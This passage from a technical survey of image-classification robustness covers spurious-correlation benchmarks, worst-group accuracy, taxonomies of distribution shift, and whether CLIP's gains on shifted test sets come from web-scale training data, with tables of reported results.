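| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 82.6 | 28.3 | 60.1 |
| Drawing classes equally often | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 31.4 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 83.1 | 31.1 | 64.5 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 81.4 | 26.3 | 66.2 |

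Last-layer retraining has the highest average, but its whole advantage over ERM comes from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and another set of chest X-rays. On the other eight, it does slightly worse than ERM on average.

The type of shift explains much of this pattern. Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their main problem and measured how balancing the data used to train the last layer changed worst-group accuracy. Balancing raised it by 8.1 points where the problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9 where some classes were rare. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test contained attributes missing from training, as in BREEDS. In that last case, the new images may require features that the network never learned, which reweighting the learned features can't supply. Pretraining on larger and more varied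 image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* found that the benchmarks also differ in which methods score best. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts, are negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. This ranking seems to depend on the setting, because last-layer retraining had the highest score on both datasets in Yang and colleagues' main experiment.

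The paper proposes choosing a method by its results on the most similar benchmark. To measure similarity, it trains one network with ERM and another with the groups reweighted, and compares how well each predicts the labels of the worst group:

K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network) ]

K is high when the spurious correlation is the main difficulty. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. A developer with a new dataset would compute its K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Compared with always using Group DRO, which has the best average over all the benchmarks, this rule raised worst-group accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points on six of eight datasets and lowered it by 0.9 and 3.6 points on the other two, so the evidence for the rule is weak.

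### High worst-group accuracy with low precision

A classifier can have high accuracy in every group and still be wrong most of the time when it predicts a particular class. In CelebA, 2% of the men are blond, or 20 in every 1,000. A classifier with 90% accuracy on both blond and non-blond men would correctly label 18 of those 20 as blond, but it would also label 98 of the other 980 as blond. Only 18 of its 116 "blond" predictions would be correct, a precision of about 16%.

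Yang and colleagues found this conflict in practice. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, and the relation was strong and nearly linear on the datasets they plotted. They consider this alarming for medical diagnosis, where false positives lead to unnecessary tests. The problem doesn't show up in worst-group accuracy, which is calculated separately for each group and doesn't account for how common the groups are.

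### Who chooses the groups?

Someone has to decide in advance which attributes matter and then label them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training data alone cannot determine which attributes matter. Two causal explanations can fit the same data equally well but imply that different features will remain reliable.

The choice does not have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender in these photographs, and a developer who has not thought of the relevant attribute may not happen to label one.

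The labels themselves can also be objectionable. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* argues that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

### Small groups and noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy often depends on very few images. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for Group DRO on CelebA, with a standard error of 2.3 points. This implies that the worst group has fewer than 200 of the almost 20,000 test images. Living17 has about 100 test images per class, so a score near 30% has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, and most differences between methods are no larger than that. In Yang and colleagues' results on NICO++, some methods score exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful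 of test images.

Taking the minimum also biases the score downwards. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups and each group has 100 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 74% on average. A benchmark with many small groups can therefore appear to show a disparity where none exists.

Small groups are an even bigger problem in validation sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports erratic results for several methods, including Group DRO, and attributes them to validation sets with only two images per minority group. Accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would score 100% almost half the time.

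Waterbirds avoids this because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. If that set had the training set's proportions, about 14 of its 1,199 images would show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which is what most developers would have.

Some groups have no training images. In a stricter version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in every training image, so two of the four groups are empty and Group DRO and balancing have no images from them to upweight. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ERM's worst-group accuracy is 46.4% on this version, compared with 64.9% on the usual one.

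### Tuning with group labels

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *SAGE* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class is a partial substitute. On six datasets, models chosen this way scored an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, while those chosen by overall accuracy scored 15.0 points below it. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. The rule probably works well there because blond men, the worst group, belong to the rarer class. It would be less useful where the groups have little to do with the classes, as with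 the regions in FMoW.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real images usually contain several spurious correlations, and a benchmark's groups cover only some of them. Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which they called the Whac-A-Mole problem. Their test set ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet images to test whether classifiers use it as a shortcut. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, the field still lacks a theory of when the Whac-A-Mole problem occurs.

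Researchers can look for the effect with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images. The classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are correlated with the correct answer. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests zero-shot models on UrbanCars and CelebA, and describes UrbanCars as much harder.

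UrbanCars has eight groups, one for each combination of two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of co-occurring object. A developer who knew only about the background would define four groups, and balancing those four would leave the object as a useful shortcut. Suppose the object matches the car in 95% of the images in each of the four groups, and the classifier is right on 98% of these images and 40% of the rest. Its worst-group accuracy is 95.1% with four groups and 40% with eight.

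## Which kinds of shift does each benchmark contain?

Most of the benchmarks combine several kinds of shift, but only Colored MNIST contains more than a slight concept shift. ImageNet-C comes closest to having only one kind, because every corrupted image is a copy of an ordinary one with the same label. In the others, the images, the class frequencies and the mix of groups often change together, so a fall in accuracy rarely has a single cause.

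### The benchmarks in one table

The table compares each test set with the data its classifiers usually train on. A change in group proportions usually changes the image distribution too, so "covariate" here means that the images themselves look different from the training images.

| Benchmark | Covariate | Label | Concept | Subpopulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Yes | No | No | No | Same photographs and labels, with added damage; the label becomes doubtful only if the object is unrecognizable |
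| ImageNet-Sketch | Yes | No | Slight | No | Sketches replace photographs, with 50 images in every class |
| ImageNet-R | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Renditions of only 200 classes; a plush bear may fit two of ImageNet's class names |
| ImageNet-A | Slight | Yes | Slight | Yes | A filter kept the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, from 200 classes |
| ImageNetV2 | Possibly | No | Slight | Yes | More images with a low selection frequency passed the selection |
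| ObjectNet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; only 113 ImageNet classes |
| iWildCam | Yes | Yes | No | No | New cameras bring new backgrounds and new species frequencies together |
| Camelyon17 | Yes | No | No | No | A new hospital stains and scans differently, but the classes stay balanced |
| FMoW | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Later years, scored on one region with its own mix of buildings |
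| Waterbirds | No | No | No | Yes | The same birds and backgrounds, with a different link between them |
| Colored MNIST | No | No | Yes | Yes | The link between a digit's colour and its partly random label changes |

In ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the label shift comes mostly from missing classes, so comparing accuracy on the same classes removes much of its effect.

It is not always clear whether a kind of picture is new or just rare. Koh and colleagues point out that a test domain may appear very rarely in the training set. ImageNet probably contains a few chairs lying on their sides, so the sideways chairs in ObjectNet could count as either a covariate shift or an increase in the share of a small group.

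Waterbirds also fits two descriptions. The correct label for a whole picture does not change between training and test, because the bird is visible, but the relationship between background and label does. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land, while in the test set the two shares are equal. A network that uses only the background therefore faces a kind of concept shift, while one that uses only the bird does not.

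### A drop with no change in appearance

Accuracy can fall even if every class looks exactly as it did before. Suppose a wildlife classifier recognizes 95% of deer and 60% of foxes. At a site where 90% of the photographs show deer and the rest show foxes, its accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

At a second site, deer make up 40% of the photographs:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

The classifier loses 17.5 points, although it recognizes each animal just as well as before. Robustness to fog, new backgrounds or odd angles would not have prevented the loss.

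Macro F1, the iWildCam metric, is less sensitive to the mix of species, but it still changes with it. If the classifier can answer only "deer" or "fox", its macro F1 falls from 76.9 at the first site to 74.0 at the second. But the F1 score for foxes rises from 59 to 73, because foxes are common at the second site and a "fox" answer is more often right.

A developer who knows the new class frequencies can correct for them without retraining. The correction, which follows from Bayes' rule, is to multiply each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale. If the classifier rates a photograph as 80% deer and 20% fox, and the ratios are 40/90 for deer and 60/10 for foxes, the corrected probabilities are 23% and 77%, and the answer changes to "fox". This works only if the original probabilities are accurate and photographs of each species look the same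 as before. On iWildCam they don't, because the cameras' backgrounds change along with the species frequencies.

### Why concept shift is nearly absent

Benchmark designers try to keep the meaning of each label fixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich copied ImageNet's labels, and Recht and colleagues asked workers to judge old and new photographs side by side. Barbu and colleagues told each worker which object to photograph. Reviewers then removed many of the pictures whose labels looked wrong or unclear, which are the pictures where a different labeling convention would matter most.

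ImageNet-A still contains some concept shift, because its filter kept a photograph only if its label differed from the classifier's prediction. Suppose annotators would label an ambiguous picture "candle" 60% of the time and "lamp" 40% of the time, and the classifier predicts "candle". The filter discards the picture when it is labelled "candle" and keeps it when it is labelled "lamp", so its usual label changes from "candle" to "lamp". The students' final check for clear photographs should have removed most such cases.

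Colored MNIST contains concept shift by design, because its creators flipped a quarter of the labels at random and then coloured the digits to match the flipped labels. Consider a digit whose shape points to class A and whose colour points to class B. If colour matches the label for 90% of the training images, the probability that the label is A is

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%

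If colour matches the label for only 10% of the test images, the same calculation gives 96%, so the best answer for the same picture switches from B to A.

Outside benchmarks, definitions change for practical reasons. In 2016, an international group of pathologists decided that one type of non-invasive thyroid tumour should no longer count as cancer. A classifier trained on older diagnoses would still label these tumours as cancer, which is wrong under the new definition. Names also vary by region. The animal that Canadians call a moose is an elk in Britain, and in Canada "elk" means a different species of deer. A camera-trap program that moved between the two countries would need new labels even if the animals and the forest looked the same.

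Relabelling projects produce a concept shift in the strict sense, since they attach new labels to the same 50,000 ImageNet images. Researchers usually describe this as correcting errors, which is fair when the original label was plainly wrong, but less clearly so when annotators have changed their minds about how small an object can be and still get a label.

### Sorting shifts by attribute

The four standard kinds depend on probabilities that nobody can observe directly for images. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead describe a picture by a list of attributes, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. They assume that the process that turns attributes into pictures never changes:

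p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

Only the first factor on the right, the frequency of each combination of attributes, differs between training and test. This amounts to a subpopulation shift in which every combination is a group. The researchers made all combinations equally common in the test data and varied the training data in three ways:

- Spurious correlation: two attributes go together, for example when most ellipses are blue and most hearts are red.
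- Low-data drift: some values are rare, such as a handful of red shapes.
- Unseen data shift: some values are missing, such as red altogether. Training must include at least two other colours, so that a network can learn to ignore colour.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. Four datasets contain simple objects with known attributes, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Under spurious correlation, the best method on average was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of a picture without changing the rest. Pretraining on ImageNet was best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and ordinary image augmentation were the most consistent.

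These averages hide large differences between datasets. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on the simple datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a basic fully connected network on iWildCam. Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when predicting colour, but not to unseen colours when predicting shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

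Wiles and colleagues also report progress over ERM, but much of the gain comes from pretraining and augmentation, and DomainBed's ERM baseline already used both for most of its datasets. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and specialized domain generalization methods brought only limited gains in both. The results of Wiles and colleagues do conflict with WILDS 2.0 on Camelyon17. Random colour changes reduced accuracy in their experiments, while a set of alterations that included colour changes raised it in WILDS 2.0. The difference may be due to the strength of the changes or to the other alterations in the set.

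*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same three shifts to study several shifts occurring at once. In its single-shift tests, the training data is skewed in one attribute and evenly distributed across all the others. This separates the effects more cleanly than testing on images from a new wildlife camera.

### Diversity and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* divides shifts into two kinds and estimates the size of each. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, such as brush strokes in a test set of paintings. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but are linked to the labels differently. If z is a feature, and p and q are the training and test distributions, the two measures are

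D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both

Correlation shift and diversity shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half of all digits are red and half are green, and colour matches the class 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. For each colour, the probability of each of the two classes changes by 0.8. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0.

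To estimate the measures on real images, the researchers train a network to tell training images from test images. They then estimate how common each of its features is in the two datasets, and with which labels. Some of the results are:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
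| CelebA (rearranged) | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The estimates look sensible for PACS and Colored MNIST, where the cause of the shift is known, but less so elsewhere. The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the maximum of 1, and its margin of error covers most of the scale. ImageNet-R contains only styles that ImageNet excludes, yet its diversity shift is just 0.06. ImageNetV2's correlation shift is larger than that of the CelebA version rearranged to link hair colour and gender.

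The ImageNetV2 score of 0.49 is especially doubtful. The dataset has ten images in each of 1,000 classes, so any estimate of how features relate to labels is noisy. Noise tends to raise the score because the formula adds up absolute differences. It may not explain the whole score, since data with no shift scored 0.00 in the same study. Running the method on two random samples from ImageNet, each with ten images per class, would show how much of the 0.49 is noise.

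Different training methods seem to do better on each kind of shift, though the margins are small. *OoD-Bench* gives a method one point for each dataset where it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracts one for each where it trails by more than that. RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most, scored +2 on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and −1 on three with mainly correlation shift. Group DRO scored −1 and +1 on the same two groups. But RSC's gains on the diversity-shift datasets were at most 1.3 percentage points, and Group DRO's +1 came entirely from Colored MNIST.

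Diversity shift and correlation shift do not cover all four standard kinds of shift. Their definitions exclude label shift by assuming that classes are equally common in both datasets, or have been reweighted to be so, and exclude true concept shift by assuming that the labelling rule never changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and correlation shift as a change in a hidden variable that affects both the features and the label.

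### Splitting a drop in accuracy into parts

A large shift can be harmless, so a developer may care more about how much accuracy each kind costs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's errors on inputs that are common in both the training and the new data. Their method, DISDE, works as follows:

1. Train a second classifier to tell training inputs from new inputs.
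2. Define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs this classifier cannot place: s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).
3. Measure the model's average loss on held-out training-distribution data (L_P), on the same data reweighted to resemble S (L_PS), on the new data reweighted to resemble S (L_QS), and on the new data as they are (L_Q).
4. Split the total change:

L_Q − L_P = (L_PS − L_P) + (L_QS − L_PS) + (L_Q − L_QS)

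The first part of the performance drop comes from a larger share of hard inputs that training already covered, and reweighting the training data may reduce it. The second comes from a changed relation between inputs and labels, and addressing it may require new labels or more information about each case. The third comes from inputs that were rare or absent in training, so the usual remedy is to collect more of them.

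Cai and colleagues first tested DISDE on census data where they knew the cause of the accuracy drop. A model that predicted employment without data on people's education was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. They used DISDE to attribute 6.3 points of the drop to the changed relation between inputs and labels. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

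They then applied it to the FMoW satellite images, using features from each network's last hidden layer instead of the raw images. The table shows the points of accuracy lost to each part and in total.

| Source of the loss | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases seen in training | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation of features to labels | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Features rare or absent in training | 4.62 | 1.49 |
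| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN made the features of the old and new images more similar, as intended, and this reduced the accuracy loss from changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the same features now corresponded to different labels in the two periods, which lowered accuracy by 5.3 points (standard error 0.4). DANN was therefore no more accurate than ERM on the new images. As with CORAL, forcing the features to match can create this mismatch between features and labels if the mix of classes has changed.

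The result also shows that such a decomposition describes how a particular network's features behave under the shift, and indicates only indirectly whether the correct label for an image has changed. The satellite images and their labels were the same for both networks, yet the drop attributed to a changed relation was zero for one and 5.3 points for the other. To measure label shift, a researcher can run the same calculation with the label in place of the features.

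DISDE needs labelled data from the new distribution and some overlap between old and new inputs. If a classifier can tell two hospitals' slides apart almost perfectly, few slides are similar enough to use in the comparison. Cai and colleagues note that the method handles only losses that are plain averages. It therefore doesn't directly apply to iWildCam's macro F1 or FMoW's worst-region accuracy.

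An average can also hide the people or places that a shift hurts most. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method, SHIFT, that starts with a similar split between changed inputs and changed outcomes. It then looks for subgroups where either causes a large loss, and for the variables responsible in those subgroups. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss worth reporting beforehand. This could help with a benchmark like FMoW, where accuracy fell far more in Africa than on average.

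### What a single OOD accuracy leaves out

If a wildlife classifier falls from 91.5% to 74% at a new site, a developer can't tell from those figures whether the site has more foxes, more fog or a different set of labels. The cause matters because collecting foggy photographs won't help if the drop comes from the number of foxes.

Two simple checks narrow the possibilities. The first is to measure accuracy for each species separately. If it is still 95% for deer and 60% for foxes, the change in the mix of species explains the whole drop. If it has fallen, the second check is to have someone who labelled the original photographs label a sample of the new ones without seeing their existing labels. Frequent disagreement between the two sets of labels suggests that the labels' meaning has changed, while agreement suggests that the pictures themselves have changed.

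Stable accuracy needs the same checks. Suppose that 98% of the photographs at a third site show deer, and bad light has lowered accuracy to 93% for deer and 30% for foxes. Overall accuracy is 91.7%, slightly higher than at the first site, although the classifier misses 70% of the foxes instead of 40%.

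## Are these test sets still shifted for models trained on web data?

Drawings and other renditions are mostly no longer a shift for models trained on web data, but the evidence is less clear for the photographic test sets. A test set is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training set. Renditions make up only about 1% of ImageNet's training images, compared with roughly 8 to 14% of a large web collection. A high score on ImageNet-R can therefore mean that a model generalizes to unfamiliar styles, or just that its training data included cartoons.

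### How CLIP classifies without ImageNet labels

The question became pressing in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP. It trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text, and consists of two networks that turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers of equal length. Training makes a picture's list similar to that of its own caption. To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes a sentence t_y for each class y, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP compares the picture x with all of them:

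P(y|x) = exp( cos(I(x), T(t_y)) / γ ) / Σ_k exp( cos(I(x), T(t_k)) / γ )

I and T are the image and text networks, cos is the cosine similarity of their outputs, and γ is a constant learned in training. If γ is 0.01, a class whose similarity is 0.03 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet pictures.

Later studies give scores for two of the smaller original networks, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) reports the figures for ViT-B/32 and for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reports those for ViT-B/16.

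| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32 (%) | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 77.2 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.6 | 56.0 | 60.9 |
| ObjectNet | 36.6 | 44.1 | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6 | 42.3 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

CLIP's ViT-B/32 is 14 points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ordinary ImageNet images but 29 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because the filter that selected its photographs used a close relative of ResNet-101. But CLIP also does well on ImageNetV2, which had no such filter. The simple ImageNetV2 line predicts 50.2% for ViT-B/32 and 53.9% for ViT-B/16, so their effective robustness is +5.8 and +7.0 points. The best model trained on extra data in the testbed of Taori and colleagues reached +2.1.

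### Removing the images most like the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well because its training data contain close matches to the test images. OpenAI's training images are not public, so the researchers used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They measured how similar two images were by comparing a CLIP image network's outputs for them.

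LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images, about 3% of the test set, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 18. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION rose with a sketch's similarity to its nearest training image, from about 35% when the two were quite different to up to 69% when the training data contained a copy. This doesn't prove that copies help, since a sketch with many lookalikes on the web is probably typical and easy to classify.

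To test the cause directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on data with the closest matches removed:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
4. Train a new ViT-B/32 from scratch on what remains.

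Making the web data no closer than ImageNet to any image in all six test sets required deleting 12.4 million web images.

| Test set | Before removal (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ObjectNet | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 44.1 |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on the two rendition sets and hardly changed elsewhere. When only the images close to ImageNet-Sketch were removed from the training data, the model still scored 44.8% on it, compared with about 14% expected for ImageNet-trained models with the same ordinary accuracy. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

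They don't rule out that a model is familiar with the general style of the test images, though. The procedure deletes a sketch of a dog that resembles a test sketch of a dog, but it leaves sketches of cats, cars and teapots. A model can learn from those what a sketch looks like and combine that with what it learns about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

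### Training on photographs only

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead of individual matches. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then trained classifiers on these labels and accepted images only above a threshold that gave 98% precision on validation images. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out most of LAION as uncertain.

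The same classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 training set, more than 11 million, were still renditions. The earlier experiment had removed only images that closely resembled the test images, leaving others in the same style.

The new experiment used ViT-B/32 networks trained on three sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The natural tests are ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet. The rendition tests are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five DomainNet styles. "Cleaned" rendition tests keep only pictures that the classifiers confidently identified as renditions.

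| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by about half when renditions were removed from the training data, and adding some back restored it. The drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger ones. They conclude that CLIP does well on drawings largely because it trained on drawings, and that web-scale training creates an illusion of out-of-distribution generalization.

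The filter also removed ambiguous pictures, such as tattoos on a visible arm, and it did not keep the mix of objects constant, so some of the lost accuracy could come from missing objects rather than missing styles. The third row of the table makes missing objects unlikely to be the main cause, but the added renditions may have brought back some of those objects too.

The advantage on photographs remained. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the network trained on natural images alone had about the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary web data. Neither renditions nor close matches in the training data explain this advantage, since removing them made almost no difference on these sets. But neither study removed all photographs of chairs lying on their sides, or all cluttered snapshots of kitchens, and the web surely contains many more of these than ImageNet does. Training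 on such photographs could explain CLIP's results on ObjectNet, just as training on drawings explains its results on ImageNet-R. They would be much harder to filter out than drawings, because no visible style separates them from other photographs.

Training on cartoons is a good solution for someone who wants a program that recognizes cartoons. The only objection is to treating the model's score as evidence of how it would perform on styles absent from its training data.

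### Effective robustness with two reference tests

The same problem affects effective robustness, whose baseline nearly always predicts accuracy under shift from accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet's test set is in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but slightly shifted for CLIP. CLIP's accuracy is therefore lower on ImageNet than on images like its training data, so the baseline predicts too low a score under shift, and CLIP's effective robustness looks larger than it is.

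*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows this by changing the reference test. It compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models were generally more robust than the ImageNet models when the reference was accuracy on ImageNet, but less robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

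Their correction uses both references. If x is a model's accuracy on the first and y its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

logit β(x, y) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

The line turns into a plane, fitted to models trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two.

Suppose an ImageNet model scores 70% on ImageNet and 40% on web images, a web model scores 50% and 60%, and both score 48% on a shifted set. The web model is more robust if judged by ImageNet accuracy, because it reaches 48% from a lower starting point, but the ImageNet model is more robust if judged by web accuracy. A plane fitted to both accuracies on the logit scale, with weights of 0.5 and an intercept of b = −0.3, predicts about 48% for each model, so neither has any effective robustness.

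In a test with 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.9 points with one reference to 0.6 with two. The researchers report that the gains of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrink. Adding the second reference leaves the raw accuracies unchanged but changes how they are explained, since a model on the plane does as well under shift as its two ordinary scores predict.

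The method has weaknesses. Web collections have no class labels, so the researchers created them automatically by looking for class names in the captions. They also assume that both reference sets are much closer to all the training data than the shifted set is, which is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch if the web reference contains sketches. Fitting a plane also requires many more trained models than fitting a line, a serious drawback because each additional training dataset adds another dimension.

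### LAION-C: corruptions that the web does not contain

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025, *LAION-C*) make the same argument about ImageNet-C. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online, so a model trained on web images has already been trained on many of the corruptions in the test. When they searched LAION for the names of the corruptions, they quickly found similar images. They also found that modern networks' scores had plateaued on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Finally, they measured the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the means and covariances of two image sets' features differ more. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their new test.

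That test has six distortions at five severities, all deliberately artificial:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another image of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
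- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues applied these to 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, producing about 131,000 images in total.

The plateau and the low scores on LAION-C are weaker evidence of shift than the feature distance. A test can be hard because its images are unfamiliar or because they contain little information, and Li and colleagues set the top severity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. To partly address this, they fine-tuned a large network on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, so the distorted images still contain much of the information needed to classify them.

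ImageNet-C isn't solved for every web-trained model either. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 41 points lower on its corruptions than on ordinary ImageNet images. By comparison, the networks on the plateau were mostly larger, many had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and they had only 16 classes to choose from. Some noisy pictures among hundreds of millions of training images are not enough to make strong noise ordinary for a model, so ImageNet-C is better described as partly familiar than as in-distribution.

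The two tests also rank models somewhat differently. Across 40 networks, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, meaning both tests rank about five in six pairs of networks in the same order.

### Models against people

Nineteen students classified LAION-C images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives average accuracy over the five severities, in percent. Random guessing would give 6%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall average among the models listed.

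| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
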